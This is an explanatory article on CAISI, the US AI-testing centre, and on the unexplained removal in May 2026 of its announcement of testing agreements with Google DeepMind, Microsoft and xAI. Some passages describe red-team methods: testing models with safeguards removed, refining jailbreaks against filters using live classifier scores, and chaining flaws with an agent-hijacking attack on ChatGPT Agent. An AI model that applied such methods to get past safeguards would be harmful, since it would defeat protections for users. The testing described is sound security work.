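# The removal of the US announcement on AI testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026

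## The US centre that tests AI models, up to April 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government unit that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer systems. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. Within a week the web page with the announcement was gone, and neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. CAISI was then two and a half years old, with about thirty staff and no power to compel companies.

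### From safety institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the unit in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, as Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, and its job was to develop the tests and guidelines needed to achieve the aims of an executive order on AI that Biden had issued that year.

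The institute relied on AI companies for models to test. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that promised the institute access to its major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

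Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. This ended the government's request that developers run safety evaluations and report on models with possible military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the future. The institute outlasted the order that led to it, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be renamed CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

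The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mission. CAISI, which stayed within NIST, would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, track how American AI compared with its rivals, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

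The change of 2025 narrowed CAISI's official list of risks and added commercial and geopolitical aims, but it altered the centre's work less than the rhetoric suggested. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) found that CAISI had continued its core activity of testing models, although Axios had expected a turn from safety to acceleration. The centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comment on the secure use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the US economy and the contest with China among CAISI's priorities, alongside the older work on cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

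In autumn 2026 the unit changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's page of the same name is almost identical to the June 2025 version, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Money and authority

Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 fiscal year, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, according to Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. CAISI received the same sum in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, although AI models had become far more capable in the meantime.

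Other published figures are higher. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the year's funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal programme for upgrading government technology. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, gives "less than $15 million" and a staff of roughly 30. The comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, while Transformer's article gives the British institute almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

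Money matters to CAISI mostly because of salaries. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people who can do this kind of testing could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI has still attracted some of them, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer describes its technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

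CAISI's harder problem is its lack of authority. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it, as Transformer observes, and no statute sets out its duties. It cannot require companies to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. The lack of a statute also meant that Lutnick was able to rename it and rewrite its mission without a vote in Congress. By the time its leadership changed in April 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was calling for a law to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST.

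### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model's abilities and risks before the public can use it. NIST's slides show that, under the memoranda, developers give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and the two sides share results confidentially. The companies also waive their terms of service so that government testers can "jailbreak" the models (find inputs that get past the safeguards), which might get an ordinary customer's account closed.

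Developers "frequently" hand over a version of a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the text of the May 2026 announcement. If a fully protected model refuses to write an attack on a computer network, the tester learns something about the refusal but almost nothing about whether the model could have written the attack. That ability matters because someone might later find a way round the safeguards or steal the model.

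Such versions also let testers develop attacks in stages. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of models supplied to the US and UK governments, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model first, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them documentation of its safeguards, including known weaknesses, and live scores from the filters that screen for harmful content, which showed how close each attempt had come to succeeding.

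The fullest public record of one of these exercises concerns o1, a model that OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. CAISI, then called US AISI, tested it jointly with the British institute, and their technical report describes the procedure (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small development set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults in the set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development set, fixed what they could and ran everything again.

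The tests covered cyberattack skills, biology, and software and AI development. Some were questions with known answers. In others, a scientific expert watched the model work and probed its limits. In the rest, the testers ran the model as an agent. At each step, their software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far. The software then converted the model's reply into a command, ran it inside a sealed-off virtual computer and put the result into the next message. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

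The American cyber test used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions, in which contestants exploit a flaw to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten tries at each challenge and up to 100 messages per try. The o1 model solved 45 per cent of the challenges at least once, against 35 per cent for the best of the older models used for comparison. The average success rates for a single try were closer, at 35 and 30 per cent. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 performed about as well as its predecessors across all the subjects tested, except that it solved three cryptography-related challenges that no other model had solved.

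The testers gave several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. They had the model for a limited period. It was an early version without the full set of safeguards planned for the public release, and they had to work around its trouble using tools and formatting output. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. The scores may therefore understate what the model could do for a patient user with a bigger budget.

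The tests of o1 had no pass mark, and the technical report warns readers not to take the results as a sign that any system "is safe or appropriate for release". The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the launch, and OpenAI decided when to launch. NIST published its summary on 18 December, thirteen days after o1 came out.

The British institute, UK AISI, says testing helps governments understand the risks and helps developers strengthen their systems. In the US, CAISI chairs the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which passes findings to national security officials. The taskforce's other members come from the Pentagon, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and they lend their specialists to the tests. A few weeks' notice before a model's release is useful because the government might otherwise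 learn about its hacking skills only on launch day or from the victim of an attack.

The companies get free security testing from unusually skilled people. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates software for its user. The team had early access and kept testing after the launch. It found two previously unknown flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. The testers then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

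That account comes from the company, which had an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation works. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI's own notice of the episode, is short and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Still, firms do not usually invent security holes in their own products. The case also supports continuing to test models after release, since early access alone had not turned up these flaws.

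### Mythos and the change of directors, April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company was most worried by Mythos's ability to also turn flaws into working attacks and link those into a complete break-in. Anthropic let about 40 organisations use the model. By early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched its abilities and Chinese developers were trying to catch up, so one company's restraint no longer offered much protection. The US administration, which had promised to leave AI alone,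 began to discuss vetting new models before release.

CAISI changed directors during this period. The Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The White House removed him when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by MeriTalk. Transformer reported that this happened four days into his tenure. The department gave a milder account, which Mitchell reported on 23 April. It said Burns was still being onboarded when it chose someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

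The accounts disagree on whether Burns had properly started. The department gave no reason beyond wanting to go in a different direction, but the *Post*'s explanation fits the circumstances. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were in court. Burns's connection to Anthropic should have been easy to find, since his LinkedIn profile showed him there from December 2024.

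His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, after senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office. He had then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He was director when CAISI announced the May agreements, and he resigned in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

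## The announcement of 5 May 2026

On Tuesday 5 May 2026, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Fall had run CAISI only since late April. NIST's full text of the five-paragraph announcement survives, and the exact wording matters because almost everything outsiders know about the agreements comes from it.

### What CAISI disclosed

Under the new agreements, Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to this in 2024, so five leading American developers now had testing agreements. CAISI would also assess models after release and carry out "targeted research" on AI capabilities and security.

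CAISI wrote that the agreements built on "previously announced partnerships, which have been renegotiated" to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 programme for AI policy. News outlets interpreted this differently. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) took this to mean that the three new companies had renegotiated earlier deals. MeriTalk took it to mean the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is almost certainly right. A spokesperson told Axios that those two partnerships were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). CAISI did not explain which terms had changed.

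CAISI also described itself as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. The phrase came from the Commerce Department's statement of June 2025, in which Lutnick gave the centre that role. But no law backed it, and a commerce secretary cannot decide what the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies do. Other parts of the government might also want the role. The Pentagon had announced its own agreements with seven AI companies a week earlier, although those were for using models on classified networks. Politico's *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing whether intelligence agencies should assess new models before release.

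The press widely repeated the announcement's claim that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, but CAISI had not published that many. In early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news still showed only a handful of reports on particular models. Most were about Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, so CAISI could test them without an agreement.

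Those reports show how much CAISI can disclose when it chooses to. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the computing budget for several tests and compares two sets of results. The model was roughly level with the leading American models on benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but lagged behind them on CAISI's own set, fixed in advance. CAISI's evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also published by NIST, includes a table of scores for each test.

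The figure of 40 is also vague. CAISI wrote of "such evaluations" just after a sentence that covered tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so the 40 may not all be pre-deployment evaluations. CAISI did not explain what it counted as one evaluation, so separate cyber and biology tests of the same model might count once or twice. Some of the work involved "state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased", but CAISI named none of them. Anthropic's Mythos would fit the description, and MeriTalk noted that the company had confirmed talks with US officials about it, but this does not show that CAISI had tested Mythos by then.

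The last paragraph explained how the testing works. CAISI was describing its general practice when it wrote that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to supply such models. They may well have agreed to this, but CAISI did not say so in the announcement.

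The TRAINS Taskforce already existed, although the same article described it as a new body that would evaluate the models. CAISI also described a smaller role for other agencies than the article did, writing that evaluators from across government "may participate" in its tests and "regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce.

CAISI added that the agreements "support testing in classified environments". But under its mission statement on NIST's website, the centre leads *unclassified* evaluations and coordinates with the defence and intelligence agencies. Classified work would let testers compare a model's answers with secret information, for example about weapons or the government's own hacking methods. CAISI's wording leaves open who would run these tests and whether any had taken place. Nextgov/FCW went further than CAISI's statement by reporting that the models "will be tested in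 classified environments".

### What CAISI left out

CAISI did not publish the agreements with the announcement, and neither it nor the three companies appear to have published them since. NIST's list of CAISI news contained no agreement texts in early December 2026. The type of document is also uncertain, because the May 2026 text refers only to "agreements". In 2024, NIST specified that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding.

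The announcement omits most of the details needed to judge how much the companies had promised. It gives no signing dates or duration for the agreements. CAISI did not specify which models the companies must submit or how long before launch they must do so. The lead time matters because CAISI can do far less testing in two days than in two months.

The more serious omission concerns what happens after a test. CAISI mentioned no duty on a company to fix a flaw, postpone a launch or reply to the findings. It listed "voluntary product improvements" among the aims of the agreements, and OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 shows that companies sometimes make them. But any binding duty would have to be in the agreements, which the public cannot read. CAISI also did not say whether it would publish its results or warn anyone outside the government about a dangerous model.

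On the day of the announcement, the policy writers Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that companies voluntarily give CAISI any model with substantially new abilities two or three weeks before its general release. If the tests showed a serious threat to computer networks, CAISI would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose director would decide whether a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. If so, CISA could use an existing federal fund to help governments and private organisations find and repair their weak points before the model came out.

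Ball and Frazier's plan would give defenders some time, which is probably the most that voluntary testing can offer, but it would not give CAISI a veto over releases. They thought companies would accept because refusing could look terrible afterwards. They imagined a developer releasing a capable hacking model days before the November elections and then facing claims that someone had used it to tamper with the vote. They also warned that companies would cooperate only if they trusted CISA not to leak what it learned.

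### What the companies said

Of the three companies, only Microsoft commented at any length. Google declined to comment and xAI did not immediately respond, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, a blog post of 5 May, announced the company's agreements with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Microsoft wrote that testing for national security risks has to involve governments because it depends on their expertise. The company would work with CAISI and NIST to improve methods for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave or find ways to misuse it. Microsoft compared this to checking that airbags and brakes work. The partners would produce shared datasets and procedures so that others could repeat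 the tests. The British agreement also covered research into how conversational AI affects users in sensitive situations.

Microsoft's emphasis differed from CAISI's. Its post covers testing of its most advanced models, but does not mention access before release, versions without safeguards or classified testing. Microsoft promised to apply what it learned to its products and to share lessons, but did not commit to delaying a launch if a test went badly. None of this contradicts the announcement, but it means the public had only CAISI's word for the promise of early access, which had made headlines.

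The software industry's first response was positive. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was "the right institutional home within government" for this work and praised its role in bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". CAISI had no power to compel companies, which gave those that wanted to avoid mandatory vetting good reason to support it.

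### A turn toward safety?

Axios described the agreements as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach of rapid innovation without guardrails, and its headline described a pivot "toward safety". The next day, Goldman (2026) wrote in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had once rejected. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told her that it was a complete reversal, but feared that the administration would use evaluations as a political tool.

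The announcement alone does not support such a strong reading. CAISI had kept testing models throughout Trump's term, and the new agreements extended that voluntary work to more companies. The word "safety" was in the headline of the 2024 announcement but does not appear in the text of the 2026 one. CAISI wrote instead about security, measurement and international competition.

Talk of a reversal came more from other news than from the announcement itself. On Monday 4 May, *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering a system for vetting models before release. On Tuesday, Politico reported that the system might require companies to go through the government first. CAISI announced the voluntary agreements the same day, so it was easy to take them for the first stage of a compulsory scheme.

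Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, strengthened that impression on Wednesday 6 May. He told Fox Business that the administration was studying "possibly an executive order" to set out a process for future models that might create vulnerabilities. Developers would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Other outlets' transcriptions differ by a word or two, but all include the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The process would probably apply first to Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *White House weighs safety reviews for frontier AI models*. Hassett said that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was already coordinating with Anthropic about it.

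Hassett was describing a possible order, not CAISI's agreements. A drug company must supply evidence and get FDA approval before it can sell a new medicine in the US, but a developer that works with CAISI can, as far as the public record shows, release its model whatever the tests find. Daniel Castro told Politico that this difference alarmed companies because, if the government could withhold approval, one developer might lose weeks or months of sales while a rival went ahead. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta.

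The president's power to impose such a system alone was also doubtful. Ball and Frazier thought the Defense Production Act was the most plausible legal basis, since Biden had used it in 2023 to require AI testing. The act lets a president collect information from industry, pay for the production of critical materials and make companies prioritise defence contracts. They thought none of these powers neatly covered forcing a developer to submit its model for vetting, but acknowledged that it was hard to judge firmly before the administration had set out its own legal theory.

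That night Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that Trump and his administration were "not in the business of picking winners and losers" on AI and cyber security, as Bloomberg Law's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) reported. She added that the White House's approach "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy, to drive safe deployment". It was the fourth post from an account she had opened the week before. The post, as quoted in the press, mentioned neither Hassett nor CAISI, but Politico reported that concern about the administration's mixed signals had prompted it.

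On 7 May a senior White House official told Politico that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the aim was "partnership" with companies. The official added that only "one or two people" wanted government regulation. David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also played down the comparison, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

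These reported remarks were aimed at compulsory approval, which CAISI had not announced, and none of them disowned its agreements. But by Friday 8 May even some of Trump's former staff found the administration's position hard to follow. One told The Hill that the "flip-flopping" showed there was "no clear direction or leader driving the agenda" (*White House scrambles to tame AI fears*, 2026).

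## How the page disappeared and who noticed

NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026 was probably online for about three days. By the afternoon of Monday 11 May, links to it led to an error message. The most precise evidence of when it was removed is a social media post by a *Washington Post* reporter, who wrote that the page had come down "last Friday".

### The date of the removal

"Last Friday" here refers to 8 May, the only Friday between the announcement and the error message. The *Post* was following the subject closely. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a split in the administration over who should evaluate AI models. Defense One (2026) dates that article to a Monday, evidently 11 May.

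Uren (2026) also reports, in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, a cybersecurity newsletter of 15 May, that CAISI took the page down on a Friday. He places the removal at the end of the week in which Politico reported on a possible vetting system and the White House then backed away from it, so he must mean 8 May. But Uren took his explanation for the removal from the *Post* and may well have taken the date from there too, so his newsletter is weak independent confirmation.

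Without the *Post*'s report, the evidence shows only that the page disappeared between 5 and 11 May. Archived copies from just before and just after the removal would settle the date, but nobody seems to have found such a pair. Still, 8 May fits everything else reporters have established, and no account contradicts it.

### Reuters' report and the questions that followed

Reuters reviewed the site and reported the removal on Monday, 11 May, in Rozen's article *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. That afternoon, Washington time, the link to the announcement led to the message "Sorry, we cannot find that page." It later redirected visitors to CAISI's website.

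Rozen added that officials had hoped early access to models would help them identify threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. She could not find out why the page had disappeared. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

Anyone with the old link could repeat her check, so her account of the missing page did not depend on an anonymous source. Gizmodo, a technology news site, repeated it that night. It consulted an archived copy of the announcement and made its own requests for comment.

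News reports routinely say that an agency "did not immediately respond", which may mean only that its press office missed a deadline by a few hours. A post by the Axios reporter Ashley Gold is better evidence of reluctance, because she wrote that nobody at Commerce would tell her why the page had disappeared, though the people she reached may not have known.

The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported on 2 June that the announcement had disappeared from NIST's website. The full article, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *White House internal fight stalls US AI regulation after Mythos* (2026), adds that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down but not why. It gives no source for this. If this is true, many of the people a reporter would naturally ask could not have explained the removal.

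The copy of Rozen's report in *The Star*, a Malaysian newspaper, contains no later reply from the department or the White House. Uren, writing four days after her, and The Next Web, writing three weeks after her, did not mention a public explanation from the department either. Gizmodo's requests do not seem to have produced an explanation that other outlets reported.

Gizmodo remarked that Reuters seemed to have been the first to notice the removal. Reuters may have been the first to publish, but the claim that it noticed first is harder to defend. The *Post* was reporting on the same dispute that Monday, and its reporter could name the day the page came down. The error message alone would not have shown a Monday visitor that date, so either someone at the *Post* had seen the page disappear or a source had told them about it. Gold had also been asking the department questions. It is quite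 possible that several reporters knew before any of them published, and that Reuters was the quickest to report the missing page plainly in a news story.

If the *Post*'s date is right, the first report came about three days after the removal, and two of those days were a weekend. That is quick for a single page on a large government site, but the announcement had been national news earlier in the week and many articles linked to it, so its absence was unusually easy to spot.

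### Which website, and what was on the page

The removed page was on NIST's site, nist.gov, not on the Commerce Department's main site, commerce.gov. CAISI's pages are also on nist.gov, so the redirect sent visitors from one part of NIST's site to another. Rozen wrote that the department had removed the details "from its website", which is loosely true because NIST belongs to the department. Axios had likewise called the original text "a Commerce Department announcement".

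Some descriptions also made the removal sound larger than it was. Only one page was gone, but Uren wrote that CAISI "took down a website", and Rozen wrote that it was unclear why "the website was deleted". CAISI's website was still working, so NIST could send visitors there. The announcement contained no test results, although the words "security test details" in Rozen's headline might suggest that the government had withdrawn some.

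Other outlets introduced a few more errors when they repeated the story. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* attributed to the deleted page a promise to review models for cyberattack vulnerabilities and the risk of military misuse. The text NIST published refers more generally to "national security-related capabilities and risks" and mentions neither cyberattacks nor military misuse. Rozen had used the more specific terms to describe what officials hoped to achieve, and The Next Web seems to have misattributed them to the page. It also wrote that the three companies had not answered Reuters' requests for comment, whereas Rozen mentioned requests only to the department and the White House.

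These mistakes are small, but they are easier to make once the original is gone. A reader of The Next Web's article who followed an old link to check the wording would have reached CAISI's general website, which, according to the article, did not include details of the testing arrangement.

### What an error page and a redirect can show

When a browser requests a web page, the server replies with a three-digit status code and usually a page to display. The code for a missing page is normally 404, which doesn't indicate whether the absence is temporary or permanent. A site's owner can use a separate code, 410, for pages withdrawn permanently. Rozen quoted the message that visitors saw but did not report the status code.

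This kind of error message can appear because staff deleted the page, moved it to a new address without updating the links, or "unpublished" it, which hides it from the public but keeps it in the system staff use to edit the site. "Removed" is safer than "deleted" because these cases look the same from outside, and NIST may still have had the page and been able to restore it in minutes.

In a redirect, the server gives the browser a new address, and the browser goes there automatically, often before the user notices. Somebody has to set up the redirect or the software that creates it. On 11 May the old link first produced an error and later led to CAISI's website, so NIST's site had changed again.

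The announcement's address redirected visitors to general information about CAISI. This makes an accident much less likely, because NIST would naturally have redirected visitors to the new address if it had only moved the announcement, or restored the page if someone had removed it by mistake. It does not quite rule out an accident, since webmasters often point dead links to the nearest working page.

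The redirect appeared on the day that Reuters was asking about the page, so the questions may have prompted it. A redirect makes a removal less conspicuous, because visitors see a working government page instead of an error message and may not realise that anything is missing. But routine maintenance would have had the same effect, and neither the error message nor the redirect shows who gave an instruction or why. The main account of the motive is the *Post*'s, which Uren summarised as "sensitivity" at the White House.

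The technical evidence is even less informative about the agreements. The web page only announced them, so whether it stayed online did not affect whether they were in force. The Next Web rightly observed that the deletion did not necessarily mean the end of the programme. However, it was wrong to suggest that the redirect was a sign that the relationship with the companies was still in place, because the redirect showed only that CAISI still had a website. Only the companies or CAISI could confirm whether the companies were still supplying models, and The Next Web found no public statement from any of the three companies about the change.

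### The copies that survived

The removal did little to hide the text. A copy of NIST's page saved on 5 May preserves the headline, subheading, all five paragraphs and release date. On the night of Reuters' report, readers who got the error message could still find the announcement in the archived copy that Gizmodo used.

NIST had also emailed part of the announcement to subscribers, and it could not recall those copies. The emailed bulletin has its own web page on GovDelivery, an outside service that government agencies use for mailings. That page was still online on 5 June, four weeks after the probable date of the removal.

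The bulletin is valuable because it comes from NIST itself, but it contains only the announcement's headline and first two paragraphs. It omits the claim of more than 40 evaluations, the quotation from Fall, and the passages on models with reduced safeguards and on classified testing. A reader with only the bulletin would know that the agreements existed but very little about how the testing worked.

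The rest of the announcement appears in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a reprint on a news site for government contractors that was still online on 22 July. The reprint omits the subheading and the release date, but its five paragraphs match the saved NIST page word for word. The first two also match the bulletin, apart from the word "Washington" at the start of NIST's web version. These matching copies leave no serious doubt about what CAISI announced.

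The government did not control Microsoft's blog post of 5 May, which described the company's own agreement with CAISI, and news articles had already quoted the announcement at length. If the removal was meant to keep the agreements secret, it came too late. It did leave journalists, companies and other governments without an official page to cite as the administration's current position.

### Whether the page came back

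NIST does not appear to have restored the announcement, judging mainly by the lists of news items on its website. On 27 June, its list of AI news included CAISI's April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro but not the announcement. The announcement was also missing from NIST's separate list of CAISI news on 24 November and in early December.

The CAISI list, which shows the newest items first, has a gap where an item dated 5 May would appear. NIST released the entry on a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on 27 March, and the assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. The only entry between them is the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

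The list includes NIST's agreement with OpenMined and a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, on evaluating AI systems that federal bodies might buy. NIST therefore did not leave agreements off the list as a matter of policy. It would be strange to include these two and omit agreements with three of the largest AI developers in the country, unless someone had decided that the developers' agreements should not appear.

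The old link sent visitors to CAISI's home page, which did not mention the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI either. On 24 November, NIST's page, under the centre's new name, still listed voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks, but it named no company that had signed one.

This evidence does not prove that the old address was continuously offline after 11 May. The page could have been online without appearing in any list, and NIST could have restored it for a time without telling anyone. Saved copies can be mistaken for live pages because they look the same and carry the government's banner. The copy with the full text dates from 5 May, before the removal, so it does not show that the page was restored. Seven months after the announcement, CAISI's home page and news list still did not mention it.

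## Explanations for the removal

No official appears to have publicly explained the removal between May and early December 2026. The available explanations come from news reports, mostly based on anonymous sources. *The Washington Post* and CNN both attributed the removal to a White House objection, but they described the objection differently.

### What officials have said

Two days after Reuters asked about the page, Axios reported that the White House and the Commerce Department had declined to comment on the record about why it was gone or whether the testing programme was continuing. This is slightly more informative than the missed deadline in Rozen's story, because declining to comment is a decision. Someone may still have offered an explanation off the record.

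In a general statement about AI policy, a White House official told Axios that talk of possible executive orders was "speculation" and that any policy announcement "will come directly from the President". The article does not present this as a comment on the missing page, but CAISI had made its own announcement eight days earlier.

In August, Hadas Gold of CNN reported that the White House had asked for the deletion. A White House official replied that the president's team was "working closely together to balance innovation and security in AI policymaking", which neither confirmed nor denied her account.

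Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on competition with China, asked the most direct official question about the removal. In a letter to Lutnick dated 13 August, Khanna (2026) requested the "specific justifications" for removing the documentation on the testing agreements, for the departures of Burns and Fall, and for a block on CAISI's reports. He wanted answers by 1 September. No public reply has surfaced. Lutnick may have answered privately, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, could not force him to answer.

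Khanna's letter is not evidence of why the page was removed. His source for the removal was "public reporting," for which he cited press articles. Most of the letter concerned Chinese AI models, and it mentioned the missing page in only one clause of one question.

### The account in The Washington Post

The earliest reported reason came from the *Post* article of 11 May by Zakrzewski and colleagues. The article was mainly about a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models, and it gave the removal as an example of the tension the plan had caused. Two people "familiar with the matter", who spoke anonymously because the proposal was not yet public, told the reporters that the administration was sharply split. One person called the dispute a "knife fight".

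The *Post* attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House, the word Uren quotes. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a summary of the article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange, instead has "sentiments within the White House", which looks like a loose paraphrase. Neither Uren nor the summary indicates how many people gave the reporters this explanation, or who they were. The two people who described the split may also have explained the removal, but neither source confirms this.

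Cat Zakrzewski, the article's first-named author, wrote more specifically on social media that the page came down because of sensitivities in the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross runs the office, which coordinates cybersecurity policy. Zakrzewski's post is compatible with the article because the office is part of the White House, but the case that this office in particular was responsible depends heavily on her account.

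Cairncross's office had a reason to object. It had proposed an evaluation centre within the intelligence community, and Commerce officials were resisting. CAISI then announced agreements with three more large developers, called itself industry's primary point of contact and mentioned testing in classified environments. Someone in the office could easily have seen this as an attempt to settle the argument before the president had decided it. This is an inference, and no reported source has described the office's thinking in those terms.

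"Sensitivity" could refer to the timing, to a particular sentence or to any publicity for CAISI's work, so the *Post*'s account is better evidence of who objected than of what they objected to. The reporters had also heard the Commerce side of the dispute, including the argument that CAISI's evaluation system and expert staff made it the better place for testing. People on that side had an interest in presenting the removal as interference by a rival, although this does not make the account wrong.

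### The planned executive order

CNN published a more definite explanation three months later. Sources "familiar with the situation" told Gold that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order on AI that Trump planned to sign. CAISI was then told to take a step back and stop communicating with the public. It could not even meet with other agencies.

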